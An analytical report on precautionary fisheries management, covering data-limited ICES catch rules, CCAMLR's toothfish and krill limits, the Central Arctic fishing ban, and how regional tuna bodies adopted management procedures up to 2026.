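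Members can also undermine a procedure by not paying for its data. In 2024 CCSBT members cut funding for the genetic tagging of young fish. The scientific committee declared the change exceptional in 2025 and urged members to restore the programme. Preece and colleagues concluded that the altered data would in effect require a new procedure, which scientists would have to test from the beginning. The Cape Town rule gives missing years no weight, so a lapse in tagging does not itself lower the TAC. The International Whaling Commission's stricter procedure for commercial whaling reduces catch limits to zero if new survey estimates do not arrive within a set period. A similar automatic reduction, perhaps a more gradual one, would give members a reason to keep paying and would fit Article 6's rule that poor information calls for more caution.

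The range used to trigger a review also matters. A July 2026 draft from the eastern Pacific tuna body, IATTC (2026), calls for a review if indicators leave their *historical* range. A recovering stock could trigger a review by doing well, while a stock that was once severely depleted could become very small again without triggering one. The simulated range is a better standard because scientists have evidence that the rule works within it. For Indian Ocean swordfish, IOTC (2026) proposes comparing a new assessment with the simulated range, and also notes that new information about stock structure might count as exceptional.

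Leaving out the clause would be worse than accepting these problems, because managers who lost trust in the rule would have to follow it anyway or abandon it with no agreed replacement. No list can cover every surprise, and a 2005 CCSBT discussion concluded that a clear process with a deadline mattered more than trying to list them all.

### Cost and the choice of scenarios

Walter and colleagues estimate that one or two analysts can complete a simple test in 2 to 12 months, while the full process takes several full-time staff 6 to 36 months, and sometimes several years. Long consultations can exhaust the people taking part and turn into arguments over national shares presented as scientific debate. Delay can also harm the fish stock. Southern bluefin tuna reached its low point while members were still developing their procedure.

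But not every stock needs the full process. Canada developed its pollock procedure in a year. For many stocks, Walter and colleagues would adopt a generic rule that scientists have tested on a range of species, and do a full test later. Pew warns that adopting an untested rule brings back the old short-term bargaining. For a stock that is already declining, the generic rule is still the better choice, because fishing continues while scientists build their models.

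A more fundamental objection is that the results depend on the modellers' choices. The 70 percent chance of rebuilding southern bluefin depended on which models scientists included and how much weight they gave each. Those weights almost always come from expert judgement. In 1996 Butterworth, Punt and a colleague proposed ranking hypotheses by the strength of the evidence, but the whaling commission's scientists never adopted the scheme. Punt and colleagues accept that a badly conducted test can be less useful than ordinary scientific advice. For Pacific sardine, scientists had little time, so they left out the possibility that US boats sometimes catch fish from a second population.

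Proponents of simulation testing reply that an ordinary assessment also depends on judgement, but usually commits managers to a single model. A simulation test at least shows how a procedure performs if that model is wrong. Punt and colleagues recommend starting with a range of scenarios wide enough that later data will usually narrow it. Southern bluefin tuna scientists learned the value of this when they discovered hidden catches, and their models for the Cape Town Procedure include plausible levels of illegal and unreported fishing.

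## Setting provisional points when data are poor or absent

Most stocks lack the data scientists need to build models for a simulation test. ICES advises on more than 260 stocks, and around 60 percent of them are data-limited (Amaro, Andrade Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025, *Workshop on the Development of Quantitative Assessment Methodologies based on Life-history traits*). For such stocks, paragraph 6 of Annex II requires provisional reference points, which states may borrow from similar stocks. It also requires closer monitoring "so as to enable revision" as information improves, but sets no deadline for revision and no consequence if better information never arrives.

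### Stand-ins for missing estimates

Biologists often know how fast a species grows and how long it lives, even if nobody has estimated the stock's size. A common rule of thumb sets FMSY equal to natural mortality, the rate at which fish die from causes other than fishing, because long-lived fish usually replace themselves slowly. Age at maturity is also a guide. In a statistical model fitted to 53 stocks from ICES's database, doubling the age at maturity lowers the predicted FMSY by about a third. The model also uses growth and the type of fish, but it explains only 59 percent of the variation, and its predictions are typically off by around a third.

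If scientists can measure the fish that fleets land, they can check whether fishing mortality is above natural mortality. Heavy fishing removes fish before they have grown, so the average length in the catch falls. ICES compares that average with a reference length,

reference length = 0.75 × Lc + 0.25 × L∞,

where Lc is the length at which the gear starts to catch fish in large numbers and L∞ is the average length of the oldest fish. Fischer (2025), in *cat3advice*, a guide to software for ICES's data-limited rules, works this out for plaice in the western English Channel. With an Lc of 264 mm and an L∞ of 585 mm, the reference length is 344 mm. The plaice above Lc in the 2021 catch averaged 319 mm, which suggests that fishing was too heavy.

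Managers can also use a standard fraction of the unfished biomass in place of an estimate of BMSY. New Zealand's hard and soft limits include such a fraction. *Operational Guidelines for New Zealand's Harvest Strategy Standard* (Ministry of Fisheries, 2007) puts the usual substitutes for BMSY itself at about 20 to 65 percent of unfished biomass, depending on how productive the species is. The ministry argued that a standard fraction can be more credible than the stock's own estimate if that estimate relies on an unsupported assumption about how recruitment responds to the number of spawners.

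*Fishing to the Limits* notes that the treaty of the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, which manages the world's largest tuna fisheries, makes Annex II an integral part of its text. The commission applies this reasoning in three tiers. In the top tier, scientists have a reliable estimate of how recruitment responds to spawners, and the limits are FMSY and BMSY. In the middle tier, they lack that estimate but know the species' biology and which sizes the fleets catch, so they use a fraction of unfished biomass and a fishing mortality that leaves each young fish a set share of its natural lifetime spawning. In the bottom tier, they use only the biomass fraction. The commission's limit for its main tropical tunas is 20 percent of the spawning biomass that models estimate would exist without fishing. These tunas are among the best-studied fish in the Pacific, so even a well-funded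 body may rely on a proxy indefinitely.

When managers have no estimate of biomass, they can look for a past period when both catches and catch rates were high, and aim to restore that period's catch rate. New Zealand does this for rock lobster, but its fisheries ministry warned against the method where catch rates can be misleading, as they were for northern cod.

If managers have only a catch history, New Zealand's formula is

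constant catch = c × average past catch,

where c runs from 0.6 for species with high natural mortality to 1 for those with low. An average catch of 1,000 tonnes would give a limit of 600 tonnes for a short-lived fish. The average must come from a suitable period, generally excluding years in which a catch limit held landings down. Even so, the formula can't reveal whether the past catches were sustainable. A stock that fleets spent twenty years depleting may have an excellent average.

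Managers who borrow a reference point from a similar stock must also decide which similarities matter. Short-lived species recover quickly but fluctuate widely, and they have few age groups to sustain them through a bad year. Long-lived species are steadier but rebuild slowly. New Zealand's formula is therefore stricter for short-lived fish, while Amaro and colleagues report advice to use more cautious rules for slow-growing deep-sea species. Both approaches make sense, because a constant catch is most dangerous when a stock fluctuates, and depletion lasts longest when a stock grows slowly. The borrowed value should come from a stock that faces the same main risk, which may not be the most closely related one.

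### A worked example

The plaice data also show how ICES turns a survey index and past catches into an advised catch. The index is the weight of plaice that a survey vessel catches per hour, which tracks the stock without measuring its total size. If scientists had no length data, they would use what ICES calls the rb rule:

new advice = previous advice × trend × safeguard × 0.5.

| Part of the rule | Calculation | Result |
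|---|---|---|
| Previous advice | Advised catch for 2022 | 1,742 tonnes |
| Trend | Average index for 2020–21 (0.81) divided by average for 2017–19 (1.10) | 0.74 |
| Safeguard | Latest index (1.03) divided by the trigger (0.39), but never more than 1 | 1 |
| Precautionary multiplier | Fixed for all stocks under this rule | 0.5 |
| Product | 1,742 × 0.74 × 1 × 0.5 | 643 tonnes |

The trigger is 1.4 times the lowest index on record, the same multiple that ICES uses by default for fully assessed stocks. Below the trigger, the safeguard reduces the catch in proportion to the index.

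The advised catch would be 1,219 tonnes for each of the next two years, rather than 643, because a stability clause prevents cuts of more than 30 percent while the index is above the trigger. Fischer also runs the fuller rule, which uses the length data and gives 1,134 tonnes. The clause again raises this to 1,219, so the length data would not have changed the advice in this case.

Over several rounds, the multiplier of 0.5 affects the advice more than the trend in the index does. If the index held steady from then on, the rb rule would keep cutting the advice by 30 percent every two years, to 293 tonnes in the fifth round. The advice could rise only if the index's average over the latest two years were more than double its average over the three years before.

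In 2024, scientists replaced the generic settings for this plaice stock with settings tuned on simulations of it. This raised the trigger from 1.4 to 3.7 times the lowest index, or from 0.39 to 1.04. The index had been below 1.04 every year since 2019, so the new trigger would have flagged the stock in years when the provisional one did not. With the stability clause switched off below the trigger, the tuned rule cut the advised catch by 35 percent, to 796 tonnes. Yet Amaro and colleagues report that it produced larger long-term catches in simulations than the generic rule did.

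### How well the rules prevent depletion

The multiplier of 0.5 came from simulations of 29 generic stocks, each with two histories of fishing. Scientists at a 2023 ICES workshop re-examined the results against ICES's usual 5 percent standard. The multiplier needed to meet the standard varied widely between stocks, and even between the two histories of a single stock, and some stocks never met it. The scientists considered a less strict multiplier of 0.75 for slow-growing species but could not agree, so they kept 0.5 as a compromise. They regard the rb rule as a last resort.

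For stocks without even a usable index, ICES usually repeats the previous advice and cuts it by 20 percent every three years, a reduction it calls the precautionary buffer. An advised catch of 1,000 tonnes falls to 512 after the third cut. The rule dates from 2012, but nobody had tested whether it met ICES's own standard until the 2023 workshop simulated it on the same 29 stocks.

The results varied greatly. For some stocks, the risk of being below the limit stayed above 50 percent because the first cuts came too slowly to prevent a collapse. A generic pollack stock recovered, but the fleet gained nothing from the recovery because the rule cannot raise the advised catch, which kept falling until it reached zero.

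The workshop then tried applying the buffer cut only when the fish in the catch were shorter than the reference length. The cuts came less often, and the pollack stock collapsed after about 15 years on average. A computer search for better settings produced a cut of 51 percent every five years, applied almost regardless of length. That result covers one stock under one fishing history, so it is no basis for a general rule. But it suggests that if managers know nothing about a heavily fished stock, one large early cut may protect it better than a series of small ones.

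ICES scientists follow a principle they call risk equivalence, which holds that a stock with poor data should face no greater risk than one with good data. Neither rule fully achieves this, but the rb rule comes closer because it responds to the survey. A fixed schedule of cuts is too slow for a depleted stock and needlessly strict for a healthy one, so managers should use it only to limit fishing while scientists collect better data.

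### Why provisional values last

The 20 percent buffer had been in use for eleven years before its first simulation test, and in September 2025 Amaro and colleagues were still refining possible replacements. Pollack west of the British Isles shows the danger of waiting. In 2022 ICES based its advice on a method that adjusts the average past catch. The next year, scientists found in a better assessment that the stock was below its biomass limit, and they advised a catch of zero.

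There is good reason to fix some provisional values for a time. Fischer instructs users to calculate the plaice trigger once and not change it. If they recalculated it whenever the index hit a new low, the index could never be less than 1/1.4, or 71 percent, of the trigger. The safeguard could then never cut the catch by more than 29 percent, however far the stock fell. But the rule also keeps a trigger in place when it was too low from the start. Scheduled reviews are the best solution, provided that scientists revise the trigger because of new evidence about the stock and not just because the index has fallen.

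ICES's assessment groups have not always followed the instruction. They recalculated the reference lengths for two herring stocks every year, and scientists who assess sharks and rays asked whether to update theirs as the data series grew. The 2025 workshop ran out of time to answer, but participants generally thought each assessment group should decide.

The rb rule cannot raise a provisional advised catch of zero, whatever the survey finds, because it multiplies the previous advice. The 2023 workshop suggested restarting the advice for such stocks once, at half the average catch of past years in which the fish were long enough, and found that this added little risk.

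Fishing companies also complain about being trapped. The Scottish Fishermen's Federation told the workshop that the rules create "loops of doom". It pointed to ling, whose index had more than tripled since 2001 while the 2023 catch limit was less than half that of the mid-2000s. It also objected that a strong brood of young fish lowers the average length in the catch and so triggers a cut, which is a real defect. Its claim that the multipliers always push catches down is true of the rb rule but not of the fuller rule. There, a multiplier of 0.95 works like a reference length about 5 percent longer, and the cuts it causes stop once the fish reach that length.

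These automatic cuts give the industry a reason to want better data, and the data need not cost much. The 2023 workshop noted that a single year of length measurements may be enough to move a stock off the rb rule. But the incentive works only if somebody has a duty to collect the data, since a fleet cannot commission a survey on its own and a government may not care about a minor stock. A research duty should therefore specify who pays and by when.

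An expiry date would put more pressure on managers, but if a provisional limit lapses before members agree on a replacement, the fishery may have no limit at all. It is safer to have the limit tighten on that date, as the whaling commission's catch limits do when surveys are overdue. For a small fishery, a large cut with a clear way to reverse it would be more proportionate than a cut to zero, since the ICES simulations show what happens when cuts can never be reversed.

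### A framework for the southern Indian Ocean

Stocks with poor data, which most frameworks treat as exceptions, are the norm for the Southern Indian Ocean Fisheries Agreement (SIOFA), a regional body whose fisheries include orange roughy and other deep-sea fish. SIOFA commissioned a framework under a 2024 programme, and *Development of the SIOFA Precautionary Approach Framework (PAF)*, by the consultants Robertson and Holmes, describes the result.

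The framework places each stock in one of four classes, from high to zero information, and in one of three zones (Healthy, Under Watch and Critical) that trigger set responses. When scientists cannot calculate reference points for a stock, interim defaults define the zones. Management procedures come in three tiers: full quantitative models, simple rules based on indicators, and procedures based on expert and practical knowledge. The consultants found no adequate precedent for the last tier and asked SIOFA's scientists to examine it closely.

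Robertson and Holmes also try to stop temporary arrangements from becoming permanent. A stock may go without a formal procedure only if its fishery is minimal, if a procedure is being developed, or if even the knowledge-based tier cannot be used. The substitute arrangement must contain seven mandatory elements and keep risk at an equivalent level, and managers must monitor progress towards a full procedure.

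SIOFA's scientists questioned the draft's use of average catch over the last five years to set some catch limits, which would be too generous early in a fishery, when catches are often at their highest. The final version calls for a period that represents sustainable fishing, which scientists may struggle to identify in a fishery with a short history. They also said that closing a fishery in the Critical zone could cut off the data needed to track its recovery. The final version lets scientists set a minimum catch that keeps data coming in. A minimum catch is reasonable if it is tiny and the boats carry out planned sampling, but members could also use it to keep a depleted fishery open. A research survey would be safer where members can afford one.

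The larger weakness is that the framework would not apply to every species from the start. More than 100 species could fall within its scope, so the consultants propose that members choose an initial list and add others when objective triggers are met, such as a sustained trend in catches or a change in conservation status. Starting with a few species is practical, but a shared stock left off the list could have no provisional point, contrary to paragraph 6. In March 2026 the scientific committee recommended that members adopt the framework, and said it intended to delay work on management procedures by 12 months. Fleets will lose nothing from another delay unless members attach a dated cut in catches to the interim defaults.

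## Opening a new fishery under cautious limits

Article 6(6) of the Fish Stocks Agreement covers new and exploratory fisheries, where states can set limits before owners have bought boats and built up a catch history. Most provisional limits come after that. States must adopt cautious measures "as soon as possible", including limits on catch and fishing effort. These stay in force until there are enough data to assess the fishery's long-term effect on the stock. States then replace them with measures based on that assessment, which must, "if appropriate", let the fishery grow gradually.

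A fishery usually grows before managers know how much fishing the stock can support. A few boats find fish, their catches attract others, and the fleet expands until catch rates fall or a survey reveals a decline, by which time it has exceeded the limit. Under Article 6(6), the fleet has to wait to expand until there is evidence that the stock can support more fishing. But the article requires cautious limits "as soon as possible", not necessarily before fishing begins, so a state could open a fishery and negotiate the limits while it grows.

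A cautious limit also makes it harder to learn about the stock. If boats take 1 percent of the fish each year, catch rates barely change, and scientists cannot easily tell a stock of 100,000 tonnes from one of 300,000. A small catch is informative only if the boats also collect data that do not depend on depleting the stock, such as the number of tagged fish they recapture.

### What a state must file before exploring

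The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages fishing in the Southern Ocean. Its members are 26 states and the European Union, and it decides by consensus. It adopted rules for new fisheries in 1991 and for exploratory ones in 1993, before the Fish Stocks Agreement existed.

A CCAMLR member that wants to start an exploratory fishery must notify the other members months ahead. It names the species, area, gear and largest catch proposed, and supplies what it knows about the biology of the target species, the animals that depend on it and similar fisheries elsewhere. CCAMLR's scientific committee draws up a plan for the data the boats must collect. The commission then sets a catch limit not much higher than what is needed to obtain those data. The fishery remains exploratory until scientists can estimate the potential yield, review the effects on other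 species and advise on suitable catches and gear.

Every member must agree to a proposal, so one that divides them normally fails and the area stays closed. In October 2025 Chile and Ukraine each proposed research fishing for Antarctic toothfish near the South Orkney Islands. CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025) records no consensus for either proposal to go ahead that season.

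Consensus gives much less protection once a fishery is established. When members failed to renew the measure for a related toothfish species around South Georgia, the fishery continued without one from 2022 to 2024, according to CCAMLR.

### Toothfish in the Ross Sea

The best-known exploratory fishery is for Antarctic toothfish in the Ross Sea, south of New Zealand. These fish can live for more than 40 years, and females first spawn at around 16. One New Zealand vessel began exploratory fishing in the 1996–97 season. By 2005, the year of the first full assessment, the annual catch had reached about 3,000 tonnes.

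Crews must tag and release at least one toothfish for every tonne they catch, and scientists estimate the stock from the share of tagged fish in later catches. The catch limit must be low enough that, over 35 years, the spawning stock has no more than a 10 percent chance of falling below 20 percent of its unfished level, and its median at the end is at least half the unfished level.

Abrams, Ainley and colleagues (2016), in *Necessary elements of precautionary management*, argue that the Ross Sea toothfish fishery is less cautious than its reputation suggests. They set out five tests and conclude that the fishery falls short: a limit that allows for gaps in knowledge, an accurate estimate of the stock, the ability to detect a decline in time to stop it, enough understanding of the ecosystem, and review by sufficiently impartial scientists. Halving the spawning stock of toothfish could also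 affect the seals and killer whales that eat them, and scientists know little about how much those animals depend on toothfish.

Scientists who assess the stock reply that tagging gives them a direct estimate of its size, which few young fisheries have. They estimate that the spawning stock is at roughly two thirds of its unfished level, well above the rule's target of half. Since 2012 they have also run a regular survey of young fish, which should give years of warning before poor recruitment affects the spawning stock. In 2016 members agreed on a large marine protected area, which keeps fishing boats out of much of the region.

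The tagging data answer the critics well on stock size, although they can mislead. If tagged fish die after release, or crews overlook tags, scientists will find too few tagged fish and overestimate the stock. If boats return to the places where they released tagged fish, scientists will find too many and underestimate it. The critics have the better case on the ecosystem, because a good estimate of the toothfish stock cannot show how many toothfish the seals need.

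The fishery still has exploratory status almost thirty years after it began. That status keeps the tagging and yearly notification requirements in force, so it may protect the stock better than reclassifying the fishery would. But an "exploratory" fishery can be fully commercial, and the label is a poor guide to how cautious the catch limit is.

### The krill trigger level

Antarctic krill are small crustaceans eaten by penguins, seals and whales. Soviet research vessels took the first 47 tonnes in 1961–62, but CCAMLR has kept the fishery at an early stage through a catch limit called the trigger level. This limit is a tonnage of catch, unlike the biomass trigger points in a harvest control rule.

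CCAMLR's *Conservation Measure 51-01* (2024) limits the krill catch in four areas of the southwest Atlantic to 5.61 million tonnes a season. Until members divide that total among smaller units, boats may take only 620,000 tonnes.

The higher figure comes from a rule like the one for toothfish, but CCAMLR aims to leave krill at 75 percent of the unfished level rather than half, because so many animals eat them. The result is around 9 percent of the estimated stock. Members set the lower figure by adding up the largest catch ever recorded in each area, which came to about 1 percent of the stock and has no biological basis. They worried that the fleet might take the whole allowance from one small part of the ocean, leaving local predators short of food even if krill remained plentiful overall.

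CCAMLR's *Fishery Report 2025* (2026) traces how the rule changed.

| Year | Overall limit (tonnes) | What applies at 620,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.5 million | If the catch exceeds it, members must apply limits to separate areas |
| 2000 | 4.0 million, divided among four areas | If the catch exceeds it, limits must apply to still smaller units |
| 2007 | 3.47 million | The catch may not exceed it until members divide the overall limit |
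| 2009 | 3.47 million | The same cap, plus a maximum share for each area |
| From the 2025 season | 5.61 million | The same cap, with no area shares |

The change in the 2007 measure matters most because it stops the fleet at 620,000 tonnes while members negotiate finer limits. Companies that want more krill therefore have a reason to support those limits. Under the 1991 version, members would have had to negotiate after the catch had passed 620,000 tonnes, and a deadlock could have left the fleet fishing. Members had accepted the principle of stopping the fleet during negotiations in 2000, when the catch was only 113,262 tonnes.

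### How the area shares lapsed

The shares agreed in 2009 added up to 130 percent of the trigger level, which left the fleet some freedom to move between areas. They clearly limited the catch around the Antarctic Peninsula, where the maximum was 155,000 tonnes. From 2013 to 2024 the catch there stayed between about 143,000 and 165,000 tonnes a year, while the total catch more than doubled.

Unlike the trigger level, the shares had an expiry date. CCAMLR's *Interim distribution of the trigger level in the fishery for Euphausia superba* (2023) was the last in a series of short extensions. In October 2024, with the season's catch at 80 percent of the trigger level, the chair proposed extending the shares for another year. Members could not agree, so the shares expired.

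The dispute was partly about what members would get in return for larger catches. In 2022 the scientific committee had accepted a limit of 668,101 tonnes for the Peninsula area alone, more than the trigger level for all four areas. Most members would raise catches there only as part of a package that spread the fishing out, improved monitoring and created a marine protected area. According to CCAMLR, China saw no precedent for tying a catch limit to a protected area, and Russia considered doing so scientifically and legally unjustified. Both held that the overall cap was precautionary even without the shares.

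China had a point about the package. The trigger level was originally conditional on dividing up the catch, and a protected area was an additional demand. If members keep adding conditions, a fleet has less reason to believe that meeting them will bring a larger catch. But most members had offered to extend the shares without the package, which would have left the fleet no worse off than the year before. Australia and the United States later blamed a single unnamed member. China replied that no delegation had asked for the measure to expire, and that it had ended under its own terms.

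### Two early closures

The 2025 season showed what the shares had been preventing. The catches below come from CCAMLR's fishery report.

| Area | Maximum under the old shares (tonnes) | 2024 catch (tonnes) | 2025 catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Peninsula | 155,000 | 164,641 | 359,266 |
| South Orkney Islands | 279,000 | 176,789 | 260,630 |
| South Georgia | 279,000 | 156,920 | 5,022 |
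| South Sandwich Islands | 93,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 620,000 | 498,350 | 624,918 |

Boats around the Peninsula passed the old maximum in May and caught another 200,000 tonnes there by the end of the season. Some companies had voluntarily promised to spread out their fishing. Chile's fleet left the area at 155,000 tonnes, but several members told the commission that the wider industry commitment had not been kept.

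CCAMLR closed the fishery on 1 August 2025, four months early and for the first time (its fishery report misprints the year as 2026). Tomassoni (2025), in *Record Krill Catch Prompts Early End to Fishing Season in Antarctica*, reported the closure a week later. The closure required no vote. Vessels report their catch every five days, with two more days to file, and the commission's secretariat uses the reports to close the fishery as the limit approaches. The catch exceeded the limit by 4,917 tonnes, which is less than 1 percent and equals about a day and a half of fishing at July's average rate. This procedure is much closer to the automatic response in the five-state draft of 1993 than anything Article 6 requires, and it works partly because catches are far easier to count than fish in the sea.

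The cap limited the total catch but not where the boats fished. In 2025 the scientific committee advised that the trigger level alone was not precautionary because the catch was so concentrated. It said the high Peninsula catch could not have occurred under the old shares, but that sea ice and the patchy distribution of krill may also have affected where boats went. China answered that fleets naturally gather where the krill are and that nobody had shown any ecological harm.

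No one had measured the harm, but accepting China's argument would mean returning to the usual practice of letting fishing expand until damage is proved. There is too little monitoring of krill predators for a lack of visible damage to be very reassuring, and members were still discussing how to improve the monitoring and pay for it. Given Article 6's standard for poor information, the shares should have stayed in place while scientists studied the effects.

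At the October 2025 meeting, Norway proposed a new system that would have raised the limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). Other members proposed bringing back the old shares or something similar, but CCAMLR reports that neither approach won consensus. Walters (2026) reported in *The krill crisis* that the fleet returned under the same cap and reached it again on 12 August 2026.

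The 2026 meeting ended on 30 October with no agreement on krill rules, according to *Growing Movement Boycotts Krill Products as CCAMLR Fails to Protect Antarctic Ecosystems* (Karim, 2026). *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026) also reports no new krill measures. The cap of 620,000 tonnes therefore remains, still not divided among areas. Key members agreed to meet before the next annual session to prepare a protected area and a new krill regime for adoption in 2027, according to a campaign statement in *The Tide Is Turning* (Eco News, 2026).

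Because the cap has no end date, it stays in place unless all members agree to raise it. The shares ended because they had to be renewed under the same consensus rule, which meant a single member could end them by withholding consent. A cautious limit for a new fishery should therefore continue until members agree to replace it, or at least tighten on its expiry date.

### Closing the central Arctic before fishing begins

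About 2.8 million square kilometres of high seas surround the North Pole, and ice once kept fishing boats out all year. As the summer ice retreated, the five countries with coasts around the area agreed in 2015 to keep their own vessels from fishing there commercially. They then brought in China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, whose fleets could have reached it. The ten parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean agreement in 2018, and it took effect in June 2021.

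Under the Arctic agreement, a party may let its vessels fish commercially only under measures from a regional fisheries body or interim measures that the parties themselves adopt. The parties also run a joint research programme to find out which fish live in the area and whether a sustainable fishery is possible. They may allow exploratory fishing under agreed rules, provided it does not undermine the agreement's purpose. This approach goes further than Article 6(6), which starts with a low catch, because the Arctic parties start with no commercial catch and study the ecosystem first.

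Several of these governments had seen what happened without cautious limits in the central Bering Sea, a pocket of high seas between Russia and Alaska. Fleets from Japan, South Korea, Poland, China and the Soviet Union took around 1.4 million tonnes of pollock there in 1989. By 1992 the catch had fallen to about 10,000 tonnes. Governments suspended fishing in 1993 and signed a treaty in 1994, but the stock has never recovered enough for them to reopen the fishery.

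The South Pacific's regional body, SPRFMO, treats a fishery as exploratory if nobody has fished there in the past ten years, or if nobody has used that type of gear there. An established fleet therefore cannot avoid the rules by moving to a new ground or switching from nets to longlines. A member that wants to fish there must submit a plan for its fishing and data collection, scientists review it, and the commission sets a precautionary catch limit. For New Zealand's first exploratory toothfish fishing under these rules, in 2016 and 2017, the limit was 30 tonnes a year. SPRFMO can decide by a three-quarters vote when consensus fails, so one member alone cannot keep a new fishery closed, as it can in CCAMLR.

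### Why agreement was possible

The parties to the Arctic ban gave up almost nothing when they agreed to it. No company had boats there, no port depended on fishing there, and nobody knew whether there were enough fish to be worth the trip. Governments could not predict which of them would gain most from a fishery, so they had no shares to defend.

Krill is a better test, because many of the same governments negotiated over the same stock as the fleet grew. They agreed on area shares in 2009, when the catch was 125,706 tonnes, about a fifth of the trigger level, but failed to renew them in 2024, when it was almost 500,000 tonnes. By 2025 Norway took 52 percent of the catch and China 37 percent. *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that both governments support their fleets politically and financially and that both countries are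 adding vessels.

The fleet's growth only partly explains the failure to agree. The dispute over protected areas also blocked agreement, and Norway, which has the largest catch, supported spreading the fishing out as part of a new system. But growth made every compromise harder. The cap of 620,000 tonnes left the fleet room to expand almost fivefold in 2009, whereas now it ends the season in August.

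The Arctic agreement has not yet come under that pressure. Its first term runs for 16 years, to 2037, and it then continues in five-year periods unless a party objects. A single government could therefore end the ban, and would have more reason to if research had found a valuable stock by then. The parties would be in a better position if they agreed on the conditions for opening a fishery, and on the first catch limits, before any of them had a fleet ready to fish.

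## Getting regional bodies to adopt rules, and what followed

The Arctic parties reached their agreement before their fleets were fishing in the area. But most regional fisheries bodies have had to adopt rules for stocks their members were already fishing, and Article 6 set no deadline. By December 2026, eleven of the world's 23 major commercial tuna stocks had a management procedure or a similar harvest strategy. For some of these stocks, members still have not agreed how to divide the catch that the rule allows.

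### Thirty years of adoption

Regional bodies adopted limits before they adopted rules. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) adopted its limit of 20 percent of unfished spawning biomass in 2012, and the tuna bodies for the Indian Ocean and the eastern Pacific adopted interim limits over the next two years. A group of coastal states had acted earlier, outside these bodies, when they agreed in 1999 on a ceiling on fishing mortality for the herring that spawn off Norway.

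The table shows when each body first adopted a rule for turning a stock estimate into a permitted catch or fishing effort.

| Regional body | First rule or procedure | Later ones |
|---|---|---|
| CCAMLR, Southern Ocean | Catch rules for krill and toothfish, 1990s | |
| NAFO, northwest Atlantic | Greenland halibut procedure, 2010 | Default framework, 2024 |
| CCSBT, southern bluefin tuna | Bali Procedure, 2011 | Cape Town Procedure, 2019 |
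| IOTC, Indian Ocean tunas | Skipjack rule, 2016 | Procedures for bigeye (2022), skipjack and swordfish (2024) |
| IATTC, eastern Pacific tunas | Interim rule for tropical tunas, 2016 | North Pacific albacore strategy (2023), Pacific bluefin procedure (2026) |
| ICCAT, Atlantic tunas | Northern albacore rule, 2017 | Procedures for northern albacore (2021), bluefin (2022), northern swordfish (2024) and western skipjack (2025) |
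| WCPFC, western Pacific tunas | Skipjack procedure, 2022 | North Pacific albacore strategy (2023), procedures for South Pacific albacore (2025) and Pacific bluefin (2026) |
| NPFC, North Pacific | Saury rule, 2024 | |

The first tested procedure for a shared tuna stock came 16 years after delegates adopted the Fish Stocks Agreement and ten years after it took effect. Most of the other procedures date from 2021 or later.

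WCPFC's waters supply 54 percent of the world's tuna. Soh and Scott (2026), in *Development of Harvest Strategies in the WCPFC*, write that yearly negotiations there delayed the response to changes in the stocks. Members committed to harvest strategies in 2014 and chose a target for skipjack in 2015. They adopted the skipjack procedure in 2022 and first applied it in 2024, 29 years after states adopted the treaty text. Simulation tests took up much of the interval, but members also had to agree on objectives for fleets that catch several species at once.

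The rules that regional bodies adopted have not always been strict. When scientists tested procedures for bigeye tuna, they looked for at least an 80 percent chance of staying above the limit, which Soh and Scott describe as consistent with the risk WCPFC members had agreed to accept. The harvest strategy for North Pacific albacore also allows a risk of up to 20 percent, four times the figure ICES uses.

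Estimates of how much fishing the rules now cover depend on whether they count catch or stocks. The International Seafood Sustainability Foundation (ISSF), which tuna companies helped to set up, counts both. Its *97% of Global Tuna Catch Comes from Stocks at Healthy Abundance Levels* (2026) puts 52 percent of the world's tuna catch under adopted procedures. Its *More Tuna Stocks Meet MSC Sustainability Criteria in 2026 Assessment* (2026) finds fully implemented control rules for only nine of the 23 stocks, up from seven in the previous edition. The share of catch is higher largely because western Pacific skipjack, the world's biggest tuna fishery, has a procedure.

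### The decisions of 2025 and 2026

Pacific bluefin tuna spawn in the western North Pacific, and some of the young cross the ocean to feed off North America before returning. Two commissions therefore manage the stock, IATTC in the east and WCPFC in the west, and if only one adopted a rule, the other could still set its own catches. IATTC adopted a procedure in September 2026. WCPFC adopted an identical text in December, and both will apply it from 1 January 2027, according to *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna* (Ligaiula, 2026).

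The procedure adjusts catch limits for Pacific bluefin tuna according to spawning biomass and fishing mortality. *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help* (De Augustinis, 2026) reports that the procedure took ten years of research and mediation, and that it allows slightly larger catches now but cuts them automatically if the stock declines again. For 2027 and 2028, the western limits are 9,646 tonnes of fish under 30 kilograms and 30,352 tonnes of larger fish.

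Members found it hardest to agree on how to balance fishing between the eastern and western Pacific. A tonne of young bluefin contains many more fish than a tonne of adults, and most of the young fish have not yet spawned, so tonnage is a poor guide to how much each side's fishing affects the stock. Negotiators instead used an impact ratio, which compares how much each side's fishing reduces the spawning stock. Islands Business' *Pacific tuna bodies lock in unified bluefin management rules* (2026) reports that they could not agree on the ratio in July and resolved the disagreement in online talks in August and November. The western commission therefore adopted the rule after the main dispute over shares had ended.

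For South Pacific albacore, members adopted the rule first. PINA's *WCPFC adopts landmark South Pacific albacore management procedure after years of deadlock* (2025) quotes the commission's chair, Josie Tamate, calling it her top priority for the December 2025 meeting. The procedure produces one total allowable catch (TAC) for longline and troll boats south of 10°S. It runs every three years, uses data that are two years old, and limits how far the TAC can change each time.

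The albacore procedure does not specify how much of the TAC belongs to each country's zone, how much belongs to the high seas, or whether a state may transfer its unused share. These questions matter greatly to small island states that depend heavily on albacore. Members planned to settle them in 2026, but PINA's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna* (2026) reports that the December meeting produced only an interim arrangement, with members still deadlocked over the shares.

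At the same meeting, WCPFC adopted a target for bigeye tuna but no procedure for reaching it. The target is about 94 percent of the stock's average level in 2012–2015, or about 32 percent of its unfished level. It was the lowest of the three options scientists had tested. Members had aimed to adopt a full procedure in 2026.

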